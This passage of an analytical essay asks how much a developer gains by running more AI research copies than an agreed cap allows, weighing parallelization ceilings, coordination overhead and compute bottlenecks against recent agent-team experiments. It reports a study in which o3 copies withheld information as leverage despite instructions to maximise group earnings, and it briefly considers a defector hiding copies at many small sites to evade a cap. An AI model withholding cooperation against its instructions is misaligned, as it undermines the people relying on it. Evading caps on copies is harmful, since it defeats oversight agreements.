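The ceiling matters most for the theory that automated research would cause an intelligence explosion. In the simplest version, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Trammell accepts that such data are informative. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, the feedback will not cause an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, with or without a ceiling. If they have improved faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

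Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the usual prediction of an explosion stands.
2. It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the rate of progress, but progress does not go on accelerating.

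A cap on copies has a different effect in each case. If neither side reaches the ceiling, the defector's larger workforce continues to give it an advantage. If both sides reach it, the next advance depends on finding better ways to use copies. A compliant rival can look for those too, because the cap limits only how many copies it runs.

Trammell himself expects that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Research can raise the ceiling, although that research also has to be divided among copies. Switching from human to AI researchers may also raise it a lot at once, because new copies need no years of training, can start with the same context and can share code and experiment logs directly. Automation could also speed up research by making each copy more intelligent, whatever the number of copies. The ceiling is therefore a reason to doubt that extra copies will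 yield proportionally more discoveries, but a much weaker reason to expect slow AI progress.

Moving from human to AI researchers would not favour the defector in particular, because the compliant rival's 20,000 copies share weights, code and logs just as the defector's 80,000 do. But if the move raised the ceiling on how many copies can usefully work at once from below 20,000 to well above 80,000, the defector's extra copies would become useful.

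### Testing how research scales

Trammell proposes an experiment to find where the ceiling lies. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time and measure each group's progress. Trammell suggests the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a problem as the easy improvements run out, two effects that are mixed together in past data. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the ceiling.

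Nobody appears to have published this test on NanoGPT. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a NanoGPT contest for several days, but it compared different models rather than different numbers of agents. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes the nearest thing to Trammell's experiment. Up to 100 agents had 12 hours on each of 12 problems, which ranged from speeding up chip software to writing formal mathematical proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the agents worked separately, the gains from adding more soon levelled off. The first 20 agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 agents brought, depending on the problem.

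Simple statistics explain most of this. If the scores of separate attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

If every copy worked separately on the same problem, the best attempt's gain over an average one would grow with √(2 ln N), which rises very slowly when N is large. It is 4.45 for the compliant rival's 20,000 copies and 4.75 for the defector's 80,000, so four times as many copies would raise the gain by only about 7 percent.

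A real defector would organise its copies better than 100 agents working separately. In the same experiment, ten teams of ten agents, whose members shared notes, scored on average 27 percent higher than the separate agents. Making one team larger did not work as well, since a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four problems where Wang and colleagues tried it. Better organisation can raise the ceiling, as Trammell expects, but in this test extra agents helped only if someone had found a good way to use them.

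Two other experiments suggest that the first few copies can help a great deal. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran one, two, four or eight agents for up to 72 hours on 30 machine-learning contests and ranked the results against those of human entrants. Four agents reached the 57th percentile on average after three hours, while a single agent took 24 hours to reach the same level. Four times as many agents were therefore eight times as fast, which would put λ above 1. This is probably because a single agent got stuck on one approach, whereas several agents kept a varied pool of solutions and built on the best. Going from four agents to eight made almost no difference. After 24 hours, their average percentiles were 71.2 and 71.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

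Each agent in that experiment also had its own chip for running tests, so the number of tests grew with the number of copies. This resembles the situation of a defector with more chips, and it provides little evidence about a defector that runs more copies on the same chips.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, compared giving a fixed budget to one agent with splitting it among four. The four agents' average score was 21 percent higher on a programming contest, and they also did better on two other optimisation problems. On the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, they did no better than the single agent. This task is the closest of the four to AI research, but Tan and colleagues ran each setup only three times, and every training run lasted five minutes.

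Giving an agent more time did not always help either. Wang and colleagues found that on one problem, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while a pair of agents working for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. Tan and colleagues saw agents make smaller and smaller changes as their record of past attempts grew. Clearing that record and restarting from the best solution helped them make progress again, and it worked best for a team of four. Some apparent limits on research may therefore come from weaknesses in current agents that developers can fix fairly easily.

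Larger efforts show that some research does divide well. In the robotics project that *ENPIRE* (2026) describes, each agent controlled its own robot and tested its own idea, and adding more agent-robot pairs sharply cut the time needed to find a working method. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a developer's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. The run took four days and would have cost a customer several million dollars. A single copy could not have used that much computing power in four days, so most of the work must have run in parallel.

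Trammell's paper also suggests a test that needs no new agents. Researchers could check which past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of one another. People could have found independent improvements at the same time, whereas improvements that work only in combination probably had to come in sequence. Records of these improvements exist because the NanoGPT "speedrun" is a public contest to train the model as fast as possible. METR (2026) already uses the speedrun to compare agents' contributions with human progress.

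The largest published test used about 100 agents on one problem, while the compliant rival in the worked example runs 20,000 copies. At that scale, both sides would have to spread their copies over thousands of separate problems. The value of the defector's extra 60,000 copies would then depend on how many worthwhile problems the rival had left untouched.

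## The cost of coordinating many copies

When 80,000 copies are spread over thousands of problems, some copies have to choose and assign the problems, and others have to merge and check the results. This coordination overhead is one of the things that set Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It also affects human organisations. Frederick Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on software engineering, that adding programmers to a late project can make it later.

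### Messages and duplicated work

If any copy in a group of n may need to talk to any other, there are n(n−1)/2 possible links. If every copy except the top one reports to a single coordinator above it, there are only n−1. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) uses this contrast to argue for teams with a central coordinator.

| Copies | Possible pairs | Links in a hierarchy |
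|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 20,000 (compliant rival) | 199,990,000 | 19,999 |
| 80,000 (either defector) | 3,199,960,000 | 79,999 |

Quadrupling the number of copies multiplies the number of pairs by about sixteen, but in a hierarchy where each copy reports to one coordinator, it only quadruples the number of links. If each coordinator directs ten copies, a defector with 80,000 copies needs five levels below the top, the same as a rival with 20,000. However, coordinators pass on summaries, which lose detail, and a slow coordinator delays every copy below it.

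Copies also repeat each other's work. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test in which six agents tried to improve the training of a small language model without seeing one another's results. Five of them found the same first improvement, halving the amount of text the model processes before each update, within their first two experiments. Duplicates used up roughly a third of the group's budget. The agents that got further made incompatible changes, so the group could not combine them. The full system, with shared records and discussion, reached a lower prediction error (0.9777 against 0.9833), but it also ran more experiments (71 against 50).

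Shared notes don't prevent all duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared a log while working on software for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them duplicated each other's work on two features. The first time, neither agent could see the other's attempt when it began. The second time, one agent had claimed the task in a note, but the other would have had to reread that note to know. This is a single incident from a run of 290 attempts, so it gives little idea of how common such duplication is.

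Assigning different roles seems to help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that were trying to speed up programs for AI chips. Agents with shared experience and specialised roles produced programs that ran in 2 to 28 percent less time than those of agents working separately. They also beat agents that shared experience but had no assigned roles, by 1 to 34 percent, in all seven cases where a comparison was possible.

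### Errors that copies share

Large groups can be more reliable than their members. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if all 101 make their mistakes on the same questions, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so their mistakes overlap more than those of a group of people would.

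Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of independent opinions:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n−1))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. If ρ is 0.1 (an illustrative value), the effective number can never exceed 10. The compliant rival's 20,000 copies would be worth 9.996 independent opinions and the defector's 80,000 would be worth 9.999.

This limit applies when copies judge or check something, such as whether a research direction looks promising. It matters much less when a program can test every answer, because then only one copy needs to find the right one.

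Agreement among copies can therefore mislead. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu et al., 2026) found that larger teams sometimes gave more consistent answers from one run to the next because they were consistently wrong, a pattern it calls "pseudo-stability".

A developer could try to get more varied errors by mixing different models, but early results are discouraging. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing task. Those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points higher than unmixed ones, mostly because of their stronger member.

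### The universal scalability law

A formula from computer engineering combines the cost of waiting with the cost of communicating. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, devised the universal scalability law to predict how much more work a system does as it gains processors. Applied to copies, it gives the output of n copies relative to one as

output = n / (1 + a(n−1) + b·n(n−1))

The term with a stands for queueing. Copies have to wait for something they share, such as a coordinator or a single body of code. The term with b stands for the effort of keeping every pair of copies consistent with each other, so it grows with the number of pairs. If b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a as the share of the work that must happen in sequence. If b is above zero, output peaks at

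n = √((1−a)/b)

and then falls. The table uses a = 0.05 and b = 0.0005, which are illustrative values.

| Copies in one team | Output relative to one copy | Output if b were zero |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 44 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| 176 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| 704 | 2.5 | 19.5 |

Going from 11 copies to 44 raises output by half. Going from 44 to 176, the same fourfold increase, cuts output by a third.

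A developer that knew this could split 176 copies into four teams of 44 working on separate problems, rather than put them all in one team, and get about 43 times the output of one copy. The law therefore limits how much a developer can speed up a single project, but not the total output of a workforce spread over many projects. If the projects are independent, a defector with four times the copies still gets four times the output, because it and its rival lose the same share to coordination.

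If the projects do depend on each other, even a tiny shared bottleneck matters at this scale. If b is zero and a is only 1 in 20,000, the rival's 20,000 copies would do the work of 10,000, and the defector's 80,000 would do the work of 16,000. The defector's advantage would be 1.6 to 1.

Nobody has measured a and b for AI research. The experiments so far have used much smaller teams, and most measured something slightly different.

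### Experiments with small teams

Kim and colleagues published the largest set of comparisons in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The six kinds of task were web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, fixing software and using a computer's command line. For each task, they compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents debating, and agents that debated under a coordinator.

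Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent, because one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the firm's operations. On Minecraft planning, every kind of team did worse, and using agents that worked separately cut the success rate from 57 to 17 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. Teams split this work into jobs for several agents, and most of those jobs were unnecessary. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

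Communication grew quickly. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of reasoning turns to the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 157 turns for ten agents, against 7 for a single agent in their tests. In a large team, four times as many agents would need about eleven times as many turns. But the formula comes from teams of up to four agents and mixes different team structures, so it is weak evidence about ten agents and almost none about thousands.

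The more important limitation for this question is that Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total budget as the single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each agent in a larger team had fewer tokens to think with. That is a fair test of how to use a fixed budget, but a defector that runs extra copies also adds computing power. The models are also out of date. The newest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

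Li and colleagues let the budget grow as they put one to eight copies of the same model in a three-round group discussion, where each copy read everything said so far. Token use in such a discussion grows with the square of team size, since twice as many copies each read twice as much. With large models, accuracy rose at first and then fell. On abstract algebra, one model answered 61 percent of questions correctly with two copies, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. Li and colleagues added filler in this test to keep the total length of text constant, so longer reading alone could not explain the fall. With small models, adding copies only lowered accuracy.

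These results come from very few questions. Each subject had 17, and Li and colleagues ran each test three times, so the fall from 73 to 65 percent is a difference of four answers out of 51. The models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. Having eight copies take turns discussing a short exam question is also about the least promising way to use extra copies.

Wu and colleagues had teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents and rose again in larger teams, while the total rose throughout. They interpret eight as the most efficient team size, but they did not score the software in these runs, so they cannot tell whether 32 agents built something better than eight. An agent may also use few tokens because it has little to do. Their model, Kimi K2 Turbo, is also out of date.

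A separate test by Wu and colleagues gives some support for organising agents in a hierarchy. A team with a coordinator and specialised roles completed 84 percent of the required functions, against 51 percent for an older team system, but used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. In a comparison with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, the coordinated team completed 86 percent against 82 percent and took about a third longer.

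The clearest measurement of the effect of adding copies comes from a simple game in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026). The game divided 100 pieces of information among a group of agents, all copies of the same model. Each task required four pieces, and agents could ask each other for the ones they lacked and answer requests without penalty. Doubling the group from 10 to 20 agents also doubled the number of tasks it could complete.

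| Model | Tasks completed by 10 copies | Tasks completed by 20 copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 2.3 |

Measured as tasks completed divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could do, Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 80.5 to 73.2 percent. The paper describes a sharper loss, from 99.8 to 73.2 percent. Those figures aren't comparable, because the 99.8 percent is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted.

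With twice the copies, seven of the eight models completed at least 1.5 times as many tasks. If every further doubling had the same effect as Gemini's, four times the copies would do 3.3 times the work, a modest loss from the full fourfold increase. However, the game's tasks are easy to divide among copies, and the models are out of date.

Two other studies show how much the effect of adding agents depends on the task. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), teams handling customer-service requests scored on average 30.5 points below a single agent. About three-quarters of the loss came from attempts that ran out of their allowance before finishing. The models were somewhat newer, but all were small. A study by Zhan and colleagues, cited in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), found that success on tasks that involved reproducing existing software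 kept rising up to 1,024 agents. It rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 256 agents to 1,024 added about as many percentage points as going from 4 to 16.

### A compiler and a proof

The small experiments might suggest that teams of more than about ten agents are pointless. Two projects from 2026 show otherwise.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, written by Carlini and published by Anthropic in February, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system, but it generated slow code, and the agents relied on an existing compiler for one step of starting Linux on some computers. Willison (2026)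 reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the project and was generally impressed.

The team of 16 agents had no coordinator. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes with everyone else's. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was a single large task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

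Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for the rest, which were chosen at random. Each agent then saw different failures. The extra copies became useful again because a person had found a way to divide the task.

Better models made a large difference to this project. Carlini had given earlier versions of Claude the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini did not report what one or four copies of Opus 4.6 would have achieved on the same budget, so his account doesn't show how much the other 15 copies added.

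In the second, much larger project, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. It took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

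These figures imply that the agents communicated sparingly. If all 10,000 took part throughout, each sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million possible pairs, so even if every message had gone to a different pair, 95 percent of pairs would never have communicated directly. A large group can evidently do important work without using all n(n−1)/2 possible links between its members.

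It is harder to say how much the number of agents contributed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the company's best public model at the time. OpenAI said that a step change in this model's performance was one of its reasons for trying. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run the new model with far fewer agents and GPT-6 Astra with all 10,000. It has published neither comparison.

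The proof also suited a large group unusually well, because agents could work on it by reasoning and calculation alone and a program could check whether the final argument was correct. By contrast, a team looking for better ways to train AI models has to wait for experiments, and often has to judge whether a small improvement is real.

In the worked example, the cap would let a compliant rival have two runs of 10,000 copies going at once, while the defector could have eight. The defector could therefore work on four times as many problems of this size at once, but the rival could work on them too.

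### Copies compared with people

Most of what we know about coordination comes from human teams, and there are good reasons to expect copies to coordinate better. Trammell lists advantages such as needing no training and starting with the same context. Unlike people, copies also don't compete for promotion and credit, or leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them. They interpret the same instructions similarly, can work at any hour, and can read a colleague's notes in seconds.

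Copies may eventually be able to coordinate without written messages. Kim and colleagues point out that turning reasoning into text makes coordination slow and expensive, and that models might instead pass their internal numerical states to each other directly. This should be easier between copies of one model, since the same numbers mean the same thing in each copy.

Agents can already share their work without any human telling them to. In *ENPIRE*, for example, robot-controlling agents used a shared code archive to copy and merge each other's successful methods.

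Other advantages have not yet appeared in practice. Carlini's software started each session with an empty memory, so the agents spent significant time finding their way around the project. They needed instructions to keep detailed progress notes for their successors. Across the project, they read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote. They often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

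Having the same weights does not guarantee cooperation either. In the information-sharing game, ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent of the tasks they could have. When software answered every request automatically, they completed 95 percent, so they knew how to play. They withheld information from each other, although sharing was free and their instructions were to maximise the group's earnings. Yadav and colleagues found that 39 percent of the copies' private notes included language about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

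This failure occurred only in certain models and was fairly easy to reduce. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did not use such language. Giving o3 a small bonus for each piece it shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled the number of tasks completed.

Studies disagree about which copies need to be the most capable. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small models can outperform a much larger one and that the quality of the coordinator matters most. Kim and colleagues found the reverse in their web-browsing test, where strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. If the coordinator matters most, a developer could improve the work of thousands of copies by upgrading a few of them, and a cap on the number of copies would not prevent this.

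A defector that hid its copies at many small sites would lose little coordination on work like the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's agents wrote about 500 gigabytes of text, assuming four characters per token, and an ordinary broadband connection could have carried all of it in the same 88 hours.

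## Whether computing power for experiments holds copies back

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem needed chips only for their own reasoning. AI research also needs chips for experiments to test the copies' ideas, so a developer that adds copies without adding chips has to run fewer experiments.

So far, experiments have used most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of models it released. But the use of copies is growing quickly. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no figure for the share itself and assumed that it was still low.

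OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, although OpenAI had more chips by then. The company calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Chips also move easily from one use to another. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. A rival that complied with a cap on copies would probably shift its spare chips to experiments similarly.

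### A formula for thinking and experiments

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity formula:

R = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is the number of copies, K is experimental compute and R is the research effort they produce together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much copies count. ρ sets how easily copies can substitute for experimental compute, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

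If σ is above 1, enough copies can make up for any shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, each input adds little without the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × K^(1−a). The parallelization exponent λ then converts effort into speed, as before.

A negative ρ puts a ceiling on what copies can do. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

R = (1−a)^(1/ρ) × K

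With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, this comes to 0.5^(−2) × K, or 4K. So a developer that starts with L and K both equal to 1 cannot do more than four times as much research without more experiments, even with unlimited copies.

The table applies the formula to other values of ρ, with a = 0.5 and the same starting point. All the values are illustrative.

| ρ | σ | Research effort with 4 times the copies | Research effort with unlimited copies |
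|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.9 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |

Most of the literature is about whether millions of AI researchers could cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, which is the case in the last column. A small change in ρ makes an enormous difference there, but it hardly matters for a defector with four times the permitted copies, whose gain stays between 1.6 and 2.0 throughout the table.

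### A defector that takes chips from its experiments

These figures assume that the number of experiments stays the same, but the same-chips defector has to cut experiments to make room for copies. The next table uses an illustrative value of 0.4 for a. If σ is 1, a developer that minimizes its costs will spend a share a of its research budget on thinking. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing power in 2024, which would put a at 0.41.

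| Share of chips running copies | Share of chips for experiments | Change in research effort if σ = 1 | Change in research effort if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 80% to 20% | × 0.76 | × 0.77 |
| 20% to 40% | 80% to 60% | × 1.11 | × 1.24 |
| 10% to 40% | 90% to 60% | × 1.37 | × 1.82 |

The first row is the worked example so far, with a cap of 20,000 copies and 100,000 chips. The same-chips defector quadruples its copies, but this leaves so few chips for experiments that its research effort falls by about a quarter. With λ at 0.5, it would work at 0.87 times the speed of its compliant rival. It would do best to only double its copies, as in the second row, because when σ is 1 the best share of chips for copies equals a, or 40 percent. It would then work about 5 percent faster than its rival.

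The third row assumes a stricter cap of 10,000 copies. Four times that number is 40,000, which is also the best split when σ is 1. Research effort rises by

4^0.4 × (60/90)^0.6 ≈ 1.37

and speed rises by the square root of this, about 1.17 times. With ρ at −0.5, effort rises by 1.82 times and speed by 1.35 times.

The defector gains more when copies are a poorer substitute for experiments because the strict cap had made copies the scarce input. The rival has 90,000 chips for experiments but only 10,000 copies to design those experiments and interpret the results, so each further copy would add a great deal to its research.

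That advantage disappears once copies are plentiful. Suppose better software lets each copy run on a tenth of the computing power. The defector's 40 percent of chips can then run as many copies as four times its whole stock could before, so L is 4. With K fixed at 0.6 and ρ at −0.5, quadrupling the copies again to L = 16 multiplies research effort by only 1.24. If each copy needed only a fortieth of the original computing power and the cap stayed at a tenth of the chips, a rival keeping to the cap would have L = 4 and K = 0.9, while a defector would have L = 16 and K = 0.6. The defector would get about 9 percent less research done than the rival.

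The formula for a negative ρ also assumes that research needs roughly as many chips for running copies as for experiments. If one chip running a copy were enough to keep nine chips busy with experiments, a split of 10 to 90 would already be balanced, and the gain in the last row would be 1.14 times instead of 1.82.

A developer that breaks the cap without adding chips therefore gains whatever progress the cap was preventing. If the cap is close to the split between copies and experiments that developers would choose anyway, it slows them little, and they have little to gain by cheating. But the preferred split is moving towards copies, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows, so a cap that slows developers little today could slow them much more later. Economists have not yet worked out this choice in detail. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the chips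 that run AI researchers from those that run experiments, but leaves the division between them to future research.

The defector with more chips avoids the problem because it has four times as much of both inputs, so its research effort is four times its rival's at every value of σ.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Human staff did nearly all the thinking in those years, so the estimates apply to people rather than AI copies.

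Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If people and chips replace each other easily, a company should buy a lot more computing power when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. In symbols,

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where w is the average wage and r the price of computing power. Suppose that the price of computing power halves relative to wages. If σ is 2.58, companies will use six times as much of it per employee, but if σ is 0, they will not change the ratio at all.

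Whitfill and Wu's first regression gave that higher figure, 2.58, which makes chips and people strong substitutes. In their second, they counted experiments in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, on the view that a company learns little about a huge model from tests on tiny ones, and got −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. From the first table's starting point, four times the copies would give 2.3 times the research effort under the first estimate and no increase under the second, taken as zero.

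The results differ because the two regressions use different prices. Computing power became much cheaper over the decade, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it were replacing people. But the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of comparable size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on computing power, which suggests that they could not do without such experiments.

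Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first regression were correctly specified, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The data give at least as much reason to doubt the second regression. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what went to training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second regression, so the near-zero result mainly reflects how headcount varied with prices.

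They repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is generous to the first regression.

| Data | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

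With a different measure of computing prices, σ falls below the dividing line of 1, to 0.89. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true value for that period could easily be below 1 too.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Ideally, they would have a company randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. This would be expensive, but using AI copies as the labour would make it cheaper. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that more experiments are the best next step.

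### Whether small experiments are enough

The choice between the two regressions depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They think the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips if experiments must grow in proportion, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must do so. Small tests may reveal little about very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it.

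Some evidence suggests that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm is useless until someone has enough computing power to train a model large enough to benefit from it. But the difference may also have arisen because developers were building ever larger models and so looked for methods that work at large scale. If an agreement froze the size of training runs, they might find improvements of a different kind.

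A freeze on training would also stop frontier-sized experiments from needing more compute over time. A cap on copies would probably come on top of such a limit. A shortage of experimental compute would then be less severe for the defector and its rival equally.

### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that the ceiling on research speed is probably high. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed of around six times today's. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply maximums between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

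Davidson finds the low end of this range implausible because it would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up AI research even tenfold on today's chips. Those researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, improve every part of the software and think of much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no comparable opportunities. Davidson therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

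Several of Davidson's other reasons are about how the economic studies differ from an intelligence explosion. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best.

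These are good reasons to distrust the studies as a guide to superintelligence, but they apply less to a defector running more copies of the same model. Quadrupling the copies is not far outside the range economists have observed, and the extra copies are no smarter or faster than the rival's.

Davidson's remaining reasons apply more directly:

- Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is abundant. Fast-thinking AIs might manage this in days or weeks.
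- Research can advance in several ways, and developers can choose those that need the fewest experiments. One example is scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it use tools and work in steps.
- The number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total stock of chips. If such experiments were a tight bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed down, and it did not.

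A related objection is that the formula also limits the gains from running more experiments. If unlimited copies with fixed experiments can only quadruple research, and the two inputs have equal weights, then unlimited experiments with fixed staff can only quadruple it too. Since 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet made deep learning popular, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while human research labour has grown by only three or four. If the two inputs had started out in balance, nearly all that extra computing power would have been wasted. Anyone who believes in a low ceiling must therefore think that experiments were extremely scarce in 2012, or that the formula breaks down over such large changes.

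Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of an intelligence explosion despite limited computing power, meaning a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. Accepting Davidson's view makes little difference for the same-chips defector, whose research effort under the stricter cap rises by a factor of 1.37 if ρ is 0 and 1.53 if ρ is −0.2.

### When software stretches the same chips

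The constant-elasticity formula describes how much research a developer does at a single moment, with its present copies and experiments. Over time, better algorithms also let the same chips do more. If software becomes twice as efficient, a developer may be able to run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments of a given kind, doubling both inputs without adding chips.

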